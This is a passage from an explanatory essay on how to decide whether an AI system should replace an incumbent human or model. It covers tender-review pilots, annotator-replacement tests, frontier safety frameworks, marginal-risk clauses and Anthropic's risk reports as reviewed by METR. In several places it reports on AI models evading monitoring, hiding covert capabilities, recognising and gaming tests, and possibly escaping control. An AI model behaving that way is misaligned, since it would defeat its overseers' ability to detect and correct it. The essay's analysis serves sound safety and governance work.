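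Synthetic cases can hide differences too. The FDA warns that leaving difficult cases out of a study makes a test look better than it is. Suppose two human reviewers disagree on 20% of hard bids, an AI and a human disagree on 40%, and neither pair disagrees on easy bids. The overall disagreement rates would be 1% and 2% in a test where 5% of cases are hard, but 6% and 12% in real use if 30% of bids are hard. Lee and colleagues do not report how their synthetic cases compare with real tenders, which may have missing documents, ambiguous promises or hidden text meant to manipulate an AI reviewer.

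### Statistical tests for replacing a reviewer

Researchers who use language models to label data have developed stricter tests of whether an AI can replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a method that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the AI each match the others. The AI passes if, for at least half of the people, it does at least about as well as the person left out, with statistical confidence.

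*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to cases where different people judge different items. The test draws three human judgements for each item, replaces one with the AI's and measures agreement with and without the replacement. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the items. The AI passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that disagreement rises by less than 10%. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each used its best prompting method.

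One dataset of images had known answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed their test were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging evidence that agreement can be a proxy for accuracy. But the people were right 94% of the time, so there were few human errors for a model to share, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect shared errors.

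An overall pass can also hide a problem with one group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the human judges, but only one passed when they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups. A rule with 13 tests will reject some good systems by chance, but the other three models all failed in the Latinx group, which suggests a real difference.

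The tender pilot could use this kind of test if three people scored about 100 of the bids. The test should use the full scores, because recording only whether two reviewers were consistent discards most of the information. The 10% margin would also be much stricter than a limit of 5 percentage points.

### Finding out who was right

An organisation can learn much more by running the AI in parallel with its existing process. The AI would score every real bid for several months, but the reviewers would not see its scores, and only the human scores would count. This replaces synthetic cases with real ones and puts no bidder at risk.

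*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar breast-screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The trial could therefore compare several combinations of readers on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the AI would have detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more.

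Parallel running shows where people and the AI disagree, but somebody still has to find out which was right. Chen and colleagues suggest saving expensive checks for disagreements in critical cases. This saves money but misses every case where people and the AI agree on a wrong answer. The FDA describes a better design, in which experts check all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. The analysis must then account for disagreements being over-represented among the checked cases.

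For example, if the AI system and the existing process disagreed on six of 200 bids, experts could check those six and 59 of the others. If the agreed decisions on all 59 were right, the organisation could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agreed decisions were wrong. At 15 expert-hours per bid, this would take about 975 hours, compared with 3,000 for checking all 200.

Seeded cases take less work to score because the organisation already knows the right answer. Staff could take a real bid and remove a compulsory certificate, add an error to the price, or submit two copies that differ only in the supplier's name. About 60 seeded faults for each kind of reviewing pair would usually be enough to tell a pair that catches 90% of them from one that catches 70%. The method tests only for faults someone has thought of, so it can't show whether reviewers judge the overall quality of a bid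 well.

Sometimes the right answers become known later. The MASAI breast-screening trial waited up to two years for cancers that screening had missed to be discovered. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening caught 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms. A government could likewise assign tenders at random to pairs of humans or AI-human pairs and later compare cost overruns, failed contracts and fraud. But it wouldn't learn how the losing bidders would have performed, and a newer model would probably have replaced the one in the trial by the time the results came in.

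### Building a sound human baseline

All these designs depend on which people the AI is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits a general claim about human ability, but a tender office needs to know how its own reviewers perform with their usual training and workload.

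*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at designing research experiments, set a much higher standard. It recruited 24 experienced researchers, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparation and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A system that falls short of that baseline could still be better than the typical person doing the job.

People and AI should also work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for the same instructions, answer format and tools. *TasteVal* gave the experts the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI systems, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. A tender office whose reviewers already use AI should let them use it in the trial too, because the new system would replace AI-assisted review.

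*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the uncertainty in the results and any important differences between the human and AI tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) also recommends publishing each person's answers, so that others can see the gap between the best and worst performers. In the tender trial, those answers would show how much the human pairs differed. If some pairs were inconsistent 1% of the time and others 5%, the choice of reviewers could easily account for a gap of 0.2 points.

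## Should a frontier AI model be judged by a fixed limit or against models already in use?

A tender office knows which job its AI reviewer will do and whose work it will take over, but the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, doesn't. People use the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and run experiments, and a few will try to commit crimes with it. The developer can set a fixed limit on how dangerous the model may be, or it can ask how much danger the model adds beyond that from similar models already in use. The large developers do both, often in the same document.

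### How developers decide what to release

More than a dozen AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle extreme risks from their models. The frameworks usually cover models that help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, and models that act against human intentions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the frameworks typically have two steps.

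First, the developer tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, meaning it has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology", which might help somebody make a biological weapon. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's files, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

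Setting a fixed limit for each danger creates a pass-all-tests rule. If a model could help with a biological attack, its inability to help with a cyberattack does not make up for that. But a model that crosses a limit is first given more safeguards and is rejected only if those are inadequate, so the rule can be strict without keeping the model off the market.

Capability is only a stand-in for danger. Koessler and colleagues contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit risk directly. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but testing the model alone cannot determine how much it raises that chance.

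Some limits that look absolute also contain a comparison. Amazon's February 2025 framework bases its limits on whether a model offers material "uplift" beyond published research and existing tools, such as internet search. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared a model's danger, before safeguards were applied, with a fixed 2023 baseline.

### What a risk report argues

Anthropic also publishes a periodic assessment of the risk from all its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a safety case about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The case has eight main claims. In outline, it adds up the risk from each kind of misalignment:

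risk = sum over kinds of misalignment of (chance the model has it × harm it would do × chance the safeguards fail to stop that harm)

This argument can hold even when one factor is bad, which a pass-all-tests rule would not allow. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so the first factor, the likelihood that misalignment exists, is high for known misalignment. It argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against undetected misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour. For that case, it relies mostly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

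Most of the case depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to work against human oversight without leaving evidence. If the models had them, Anthropic could be only slightly reassured by having seen no severe misalignment.

The case for the safeguards also depends on Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would probably have to make several attempts to do serious harm, and that detecting one might be enough to stop it. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each of ten attempts, independently of the others, it would catch at least one about 97% of the time. With a 10% chance per attempt, that falls to about 65%. If every attempt goes through the same blind spot, further attempts hardly raise the chance of detection.

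### METR's reviews of the evidence

Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic was judging the risk against a fixed level, though not a numerical one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with it as a best guess. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence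 suggested.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case on the risk from automated research and development, which is that models take over research and speed it up to a catastrophic degree. METR (2026) agreed with the February report's claim that this risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. That evidence included an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

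On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report and draws on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

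| Anthropic's claim | METR on the conclusion | METR's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, February: very low risk | Agreed | Evidence inadequate |
| Misalignment, August: low risk | Agreed, as a best guess | Report far from adequate to rule misalignment out |
| Automated R&D, August: low risk | Agreed | Models may have crossed the early warning threshold |

These models would have passed if the rule relied on an independent evaluator's best estimate, but would have failed on the first two counts if the developer's own evidence had to establish low risk. The US military faces a similar choice in its reliability tests.

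The stricter rule would also have prevented some of the evidence from appearing, since nobody can report on how the public uses an unreleased model. Learning from release works for harms that show up early and can be reversed, but a loss of control over a model might show up late and be irreversible.

METR's reasons for agreeing may not hold for later models, either. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the next model needs a new safety argument.

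What an outside reviewer can establish also depends on access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its assessments.

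Access alone won't settle what counts as low risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She recommends that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence. On this view, a fixed limit on the risk of losing control is a goal for future standards, and nobody can yet apply one as aviation regulators apply theirs.

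### One model, several baselines

Comparing a model with those already in use avoids part of this difficulty. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and data on them are scarce. The brief considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general. But the result depends heavily on the baseline.

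In this invented example, a company estimates a 4% chance that some amateur group will carry out a certain kind of attack within a year if the new model is available. The company will release a model only if it raises that chance by no more than one percentage point.

| Baseline | Chance of an attack | Rise with the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 3.0 points | Reject |
| Models available in 2023 | 1.2% | 2.8 points | Reject |
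| The company's last model | 3.4% | 0.6 points | Accept |
| A competitor's best model | 3.9% | 0.1 points | Accept |

A fixed limit of 3% on the total chance would also rule out the model. But rejecting the model would leave the chance at 3.9%, because the competitor's model would still be available and one company can't enforce a limit on a risk that several companies create.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which type they used.

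The two figures are useful for different decisions. The post-AI figure of 0.1 points is the right one for predicting what this release will change, provided the competitor's model would stay in use. A government deciding whether to intervene would need the pre-AI figure of 3 points, which measures how far AI as a whole has raised the danger. A company that publishes only the smaller figure leaves out most of that increase.

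### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Williams and colleagues examined the thirteen safety frameworks that existed by October 2025 and found that at least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and version | What it takes into account |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passing a threshold, or about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards |
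| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's highly capable system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the harm would happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

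Anthropic and OpenAI both said what they might do in response. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the authorities.

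OpenAI's clause had more conditions. The company had to confirm rigorously that the other developer lacked comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also had to stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

Companies revise these documents often. Google DeepMind had dropped one such passage by September 2025, and Anthropic's August 2026 report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

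### The case for judging marginal risk

The main argument for these clauses is that a safeguard on one model burdens the company but does little to make the world safer if criminals can get the same help from another model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers who keep to a fixed historical standard could fall behind less careful ones, and that such a standard doesn't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

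Comparing a model with those already in use can also prevent the false rejections that pass-all-tests rules cause. Suppose two companies offer health advice through chatbots and each has a million users. The careful company's model gives dangerous advice to 20 of its users, and the other company's gives it to 50. If a limit of 10 per million forced only the careful company to withdraw its model, and its users switched to the other one, 30 more people would receive dangerous advice.

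That is a reason to let the safer model compete, but not to make it less safe. Suppose the careful company relaxes its safeguards and the number rises from 20 to 45. Its model is still safer than its competitor's, but the combined total rises from 70 to 95. OpenAI's condition about staying more protective would allow this change, and only its condition about overall risk would prevent it.

The two arguments are easy to confuse because they use the same baseline. In the first, the competitor's model is the one already in use, and users would go back to it if the new model were rejected. In the second, the company cites another company's product to justify adding risk to its own, even though no model is being replaced.

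### Can a company know that its safeguards make no difference?

To use such a clause honestly, a company must establish that the competitor's model has dangerous capabilities, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these judgements is very difficult.

Companies struggle with the first two even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document of that name, describes a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous content, that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. A company that can miss such a gap in its own safeguards is poorly placed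 to measure a competitor's safeguards from outside.

Commercial pressure could bias these judgements too. A company that wants to save money or release sooner has a reason to overrate its own protections and underrate everybody else's.

The third judgement depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk to stay the same:

- criminals already know about the competitor's dangerous model;
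- they can switch to it easily;
- they gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a criminal might know only the famous model and fail because its safeguards work. Two models with different strengths might also help with different parts of an attack.

The harm from accidents, such as harmful medical advice, grows with the number of people exposed. Loss of control is different because each dangerous model adds another chance of it happening. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could roughly double the risk, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

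The clauses are therefore easiest to defend for a narrow kind of misuse, in which a well-known, easily available model already gives attackers everything they need. They are hardest to defend for loss of control, the danger developers have the most trouble measuring.

### How small steps make a large total

Even accurate comparisons with models already in use can let total risk rise. Suppose six companies each release four models a year, and each release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of some disaster. Every model stays within a limit of one point per release, but together they add 2.4 points a year. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members use such comparisons, calls this "risk creep". Medical devices drift in the same way, except that with AI models several companies move the baseline at once.

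A company can also stay within the limit by splitting a large increase across several releases. Under a one-point limit, four successive versions that each add half a point would all pass, although a single model that added the same two points would fail. The limit therefore doesn't cap the total rise over a year.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort, and in the table above it would reveal the rise of 3 points behind the increase of 0.1. Preparing to reduce total risk requires someone to decide how much is unacceptable, so even a relative standard eventually needs a fixed limit.

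When the danger is large, marginal risk calculations can also leave out most of the total risk. Suppose three companies each have an independent 60% chance of causing the same global disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 93.6%. If any one company stopped, the chance would still be 84%, so each can correctly say that it adds only 9.6 percentage points. Those additions total 28.8 points, and no company's calculation includes the other 64.8.

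When each company's risk is small, the marginal shares add up to almost the total risk. If three companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97% and their shares add up to 2.94%. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable way to divide responsibility for small, separate dangers, but it works badly when several companies could each cause the same catastrophe. It works even worse when the companies use similar technology, because if one flaw would make all three systems dangerous, removing one system might barely change the total risk.

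Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have developed the cancer without it, but some legal systems hold every mine liable.

The calculation also treats other companies' behaviour as fixed. If the three companies could agree to stop together, the comparison would be between 93.6% and zero. No company can bring about such an agreement alone, so Anthropic's promise to seek government action matters more than its estimate of its own share. The promise would achieve little if the government did nothing while the safeguards stayed lowered.

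A careful developer might instead argue that its presence at the frontier improves the odds of a good outcome, for instance by spreading safer methods, and that its marginal risk would therefore be negative. This could be true, but it needs evidence like any other estimate of marginal risk, including evidence about how much the extra competition speeds up other developers.

### Could rivals keep excusing one another?

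If companies set their safeguards by looking at competitors, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom". They point out that an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Biosecurity is a closer precedent, since the added risk from one more laboratory may seem low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories, unlike frontier AI companies, operate under strict government oversight.

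Anthropic's 2025 clause covered developers "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so it could apply before a competitor had passed it. Anthropic could then justify taking less care now by predicting that another developer would be careless.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitors partly prevents companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Two companies that both kept such a promise couldn't do this, since each would have to be stricter than the other. But both could still lower their safeguards in response to a third company that had made no such promise, or if each mistakenly believed its own safeguards were stronger.

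According to Williams and colleagues, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act appears to permit comparisons with openly available models when companies decide how to secure their systems against theft. It is less clear whether the code permits such comparisons for other safeguards.

### When the newer model is also more capable

The easiest comparison should be between a developer's new model and its last one, because the developer can test both. But a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. In this invented example, both models sometimes try to get around their monitoring:

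| Per million tasks | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to evade monitoring | 1,000 | 250 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.1% | 1% |
| Successful evasions | 1 | 2.5 |

The newer model misbehaves a quarter as often, so a test that counted attempts would favour it. But it causes more successful evasions because it is better at them. People would probably also give it more work. If it handled ten times as many tasks, it would succeed 25 times for every success by the older model.

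To work out the bottom row, the developer has to know what the new model can do, and tests increasingly fail to show this. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, although it occasionally misread complicated instructions. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

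The top row is also uncertain. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra adds that training may only teach models to do well on the tests of good behaviour. A more capable model might be better at telling a test from real work, and its improved score could then reflect that skill instead of safer conduct.

Running both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and permissions, would at least separate differences in their behaviour from differences in their workload. But the older model provides no baseline for the longer and riskier jobs that people will give only to the newer one.

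### Has a strict rule kept a safer model off the market?

A convincing example would need test results showing that a new model was safer overall than its predecessor, a named criterion that it failed, and evidence that people kept using the older model because the new one was blocked. Several public episodes look similar, but none has all three.

A capability threshold can lead a developer to add protections to a new model rather than keep an older one in use. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed such a threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections. If the protections were unnecessary, Anthropic took on an avoidable expense, and the filters may have blocked some legitimate biology questions.

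Anthropic's August report also covers Model 2, an internal system that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that the company had not released by 15 July 2026. A company can have many reasons for not releasing a model, including cost and timing, and greater capability isn't evidence of better behaviour.

Model 2 also shows the limits of a rule that applies only at release. Anthropic judges that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside customers. The important decision for that danger is whether to let staff use a model at all, which Anthropic reviews separately.

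Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. The slowdown was meant to keep training from producing more of the same misbehaviour, and it may have done so. But it could also have kept worse models in use for longer, if their successors would have behaved better. Telling which effect was larger would require figures for both the existing models and the delayed ones.

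The best place to look for a false rejection may be among minor updates. An update that makes a model more honest but slightly worse on one safety test could fail a strict internal rule, leaving the earlier version in use. A company that shelved such an update would have little reason to announce it.

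## How can an acceptance rule stop bad systems without protecting worse ones?

An organisation could loosen its tests to avoid rejecting a better system, but it would then accept more bad systems too. In some situations the harm from those bad systems would outweigh the benefit, and a strict rule is right even though it will sometimes reject a good system.

### When a strict rule is worth its cost

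Going back to the old system after a bad choice stops further harm, but it can't repair permanent harm. If the candidate in the invented example turned out much worse than its test results, the organisation could switch back after a month, limiting the damage to one month of extra errors. Switching back wouldn't contain an engineered virus that had already escaped. But permanence alone doesn't justify a strict rule, because a death the incumbent causes while a better candidate waits is permanent too. Strictness makes sense when a bad candidate could do permanent harm on a much larger scale than the incumbent does.

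Software also repeats its faults. Suppose 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new form. About ten will misread it, and the other 990 will probably notice. If one program with the same 1% chance replaces them all, the expected number of misread forms is unchanged, but there is a 1% chance that every form is misread and nobody is left to notice. If ten wrong clerks are a nuisance and 1,000 would be a disaster, the program should have to meet a stricter error limit than the clerks did.

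A strict rule does less harm when the candidate would add a new activity, because rejecting it doesn't keep a worse system in use. Many candidates would partly replace an existing system and partly add new activity. If the candidate in the example were so cheap that the organisation handled three million cases a year instead of one million, total errors would rise from 4,000 to 4,500 despite the lower error rate. Whether that is a loss depends on what used to happen to the other two million cases.

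The last reason for pass-all-tests rules is that fixed tests with fixed limits leave a developer less room to play down a danger than an open-ended argument about overall safety does. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to resume its case against French nuclear tests. Judge Weeramantry, dissenting, thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof where damage might be irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the information about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI developers. But the party that knows the most about a danger may also have the most to gain by playing it down.

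### Should AI companies have to prove that their systems are safe?

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set thresholds for certain risks and require developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities stay below them. If outside testers instead had to find a danger before anyone could block a model, the model would go ahead whenever they lacked the time, the access or a good enough test. The developer's evidence would cover the company as well as the model, including its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency.

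*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers commit to deploying future systems only after a safety case has passed internal review, and that they keep updating the case afterwards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that such a regime would encourage companies to release models in phases and compete to make the best safety case.

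Putting the burden of proof on developers doesn't require a pass on every test. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could use:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting;
- control: it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring;
- trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended;
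- deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

A model that is too capable for the inability argument may still be acceptable because of control measures. The developer must still cover every catastrophe on its list, so the all-or-nothing requirement applies to outcomes, though no longer to individual tests. Clymer and colleagues also want evaluators to review "risk cases", which argue that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Reviewing both directly addresses the problem of self-interested evidence.

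Korzekwa (2023) raises a more basic objection in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. Under the product-safety model, a company builds something, evaluates it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa argues that this fails for advanced AI because nobody can yet evaluate a finished system reliably, and because a dangerous system could do harm during development, for instance by escaping from its test environment.

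One of Korzekwa's examples shows how a test can defeat its own purpose. Charles Ofria, a researcher running a simulation of evolution, wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise again. The test had selected for organisms that recognised the inputs used in the test environment and stopped replicating when they met them, which let them pass.

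Korzekwa wrote in 2023, but METR's 2026 reviews suggest that the first problem remains, since METR thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment. The objection also counts against *Affirmative safety*. If nobody can verify that a very capable model is safe, a regulator who demands proof must either block every such model or accept weak proof. Some supporters would be content to block them all when the danger could be permanent and global, but that would be hard to defend for a system that scores tenders.

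The second problem is easier to deal with, because risk can be assessed earlier. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford, recommends estimating a model's risk before its main training begins and again at set points until after release.

They also think the benefits lost by not deploying a system should count in principle, but for now they would concentrate on harm because those benefits are so hard to measure. That is understandable for a general-purpose model that might or might not help to cure cancer. It is less convincing when a candidate would replace a known system, because much of the benefit is then the errors it avoids, which can be measured in the same units as the harm.

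### Four verdicts on one candidate

The form of the rule can decide the outcome even when nobody disputes the figures. Applied to the candidate in the invented example, four plausible rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every test | 4 errors of kind C, limit of 2 | Reject |
| Fewer errors in total | 15 against the incumbent's 40 | Accept |
| No worse on any kind of error | C rises from 3 to 4 | Reject |
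| Less weighted harm | How bad a C error is | Accept, unless one C error is more than 26 times as bad as an A or B error |

For the last rule, let each A or B error count as one unit of harm and each C error as w units. Per 10,000 cases:

incumbent's harm = 25 + 12 + 3w = 37 + 3w

candidate's harm = 8 + 3 + 4w = 11 + 4w

The candidate does less harm when 11 + 4w < 37 + 3w, which simplifies to w < 26. If a C error is ten times as bad as the others, the candidate does 51 units of harm and the incumbent 67. If it is 100 times as bad, the candidate does 411 and the incumbent 337, so the organisation should keep the incumbent.

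A and B errors may not be equally bad either. Let a, b and c be the harm done by a single A, B and C error. The candidate is better when c < 17a + 9b. If B errors are three times as bad as A errors, the candidate is worse only if a C error is more than 44 times as bad as an A error.

People may not need an exact value for w, which helps because they often resist putting a number on such things. If everyone involved puts w between 3 and 10, they can accept the candidate without agreeing on the value. The verdict is more sensitive to the measured rate of C errors. If the candidate really made 5 per 10,000 instead of 4, the break-even weight would fall from 26 to 13.

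Counting total errors avoids the argument about weights by treating all errors as equally bad, which people rarely believe. The "no worse on any" rule also avoids that argument, and it guarantees that no group of people is made worse off for another's benefit. But it rejects a system for a single extra C error, however many A and B errors the system prevents. It can also reject a system by chance. If a candidate were exactly as good as the incumbent on C, and each handled 10,000 cases, the candidate would still record more C errors about 42% of the time.

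Anyone who can choose the weights after seeing the results can choose the verdict, since this candidate passes with a weight of 25 and fails with a weight of 27. The organisation should therefore publish the weights before testing starts, and preferably before it knows who the vendors are.

### Which limits should be hard?

An organisation can combine these rules by setting a few hard limits and letting better results on other measures offset worse ones. In the example, it might cap C errors at 5 per 10,000 and accept whichever system within that cap does less weighted harm. It would then accept the candidate as long as w is below 26, but would reject a later one with 9 C errors, however well it did on A and B.

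Hard limits suit outcomes that nobody would accept more of in exchange for something else. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, citing the grid used in international civil aviation, which has five levels of likelihood and five of severity. But each extra hard limit can also block a safer system, as Koopman and Widen's ban on shifting any risk onto pedestrians can. An organisation can test a limit by asking whether it would switch off its current system for breaking it. If it wouldn't, the limit is probably hard only for new systems.

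The same choice arises over safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe a risk budget, under which a company picks any combination of safeguards that brings its total risk down to an acceptable level, so it can spend its money where it reduces risk most. Alternatively, a regulator can require particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to strike the balance, and they suggest protection against model theft as one safeguard worth requiring. A risk budget gives a company a reason to overstate how well its safeguards work. If particular safeguards are required instead, the company has a reason to install them without ever checking whether they work.

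Measurement error can put a system on the wrong side of any limit. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers, so that a system close to the limit counts as over it. The buffer would be wider where measurements are poor or the possible harm is severe. A buffer makes false rejection more likely, but a vendor can narrow it by supplying better data.

A vendor can also get around hard limits by relabelling errors. If the vendor persuades the testers that two of the candidate's four C errors were B errors, the candidate passes all three tests even though it hasn't changed. The best protection is to have errors classified by people who don't know which system made them.

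### Testing the incumbent and setting it an end date

In cases like the example, running the incumbent through the same tests takes fewer resources than the other reforms. A test of 10,000 cases would have a more than 99.9% chance of detecting that the incumbent is over the limit for A errors.

Testing the system already in use can be expensive in other settings. A test designed for software may be impossible for people, who can't read 10,000 documents in an afternoon, and in some fields nobody knows the right answers. Managers may also prefer not to have a written record that the system they have relied on for years fails its own safety limits. Unless they decide beforehand what to do if it fails, the result will be ignored.

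People try harder when they know they are being watched, so an announced test makes an incumbent human team look better than it is. A vendor would prefer a comparison with the team when it is tired, such as on a Friday evening. Judging the team on a random sample of its past cases from a whole year is fairer to both.

The next step is to set an end date for the incumbent's approval. Certificates in some industries already expire, and Clymer and colleagues compare extending an AI system's approval to renewing a nuclear certificate. They also propose that auditors revoke approval whenever new evidence undermines the safety case. If approval expired in three years unless the incumbent passed the current tests, its exemption could not last for decades the way the coal boilers' exemption did.

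An end date for the old system can backfire if no good replacement arrives in time. The organisation must then stop the service, buy something poor or postpone the date, and the old system's owner can make postponement likely by doing nothing. The Pentagon spent too little on replacing its cluster munitions and then dropped its own deadline. A gradual penalty is harder to escape. For example, the organisation might cut the old system's share of cases by a third each year after the deadline, which gives the owner a reason to act without ending the service at once.

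### A ceiling and a dated baseline

A relative standard by itself allows the "risk creep" described for AI models, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Adding a fixed ceiling limits it:

accept if candidate's harm ≤ baseline's harm, and candidate's harm ≤ ceiling

The candidate makes 15 errors per 10,000 cases, so it meets both conditions if the ceiling is 20. If the ceiling is 10, the organisation would reject it and keep an incumbent that makes 40. A ceiling below the incumbent's own error rate can therefore block a safer system, which the relative standard was supposed to prevent.

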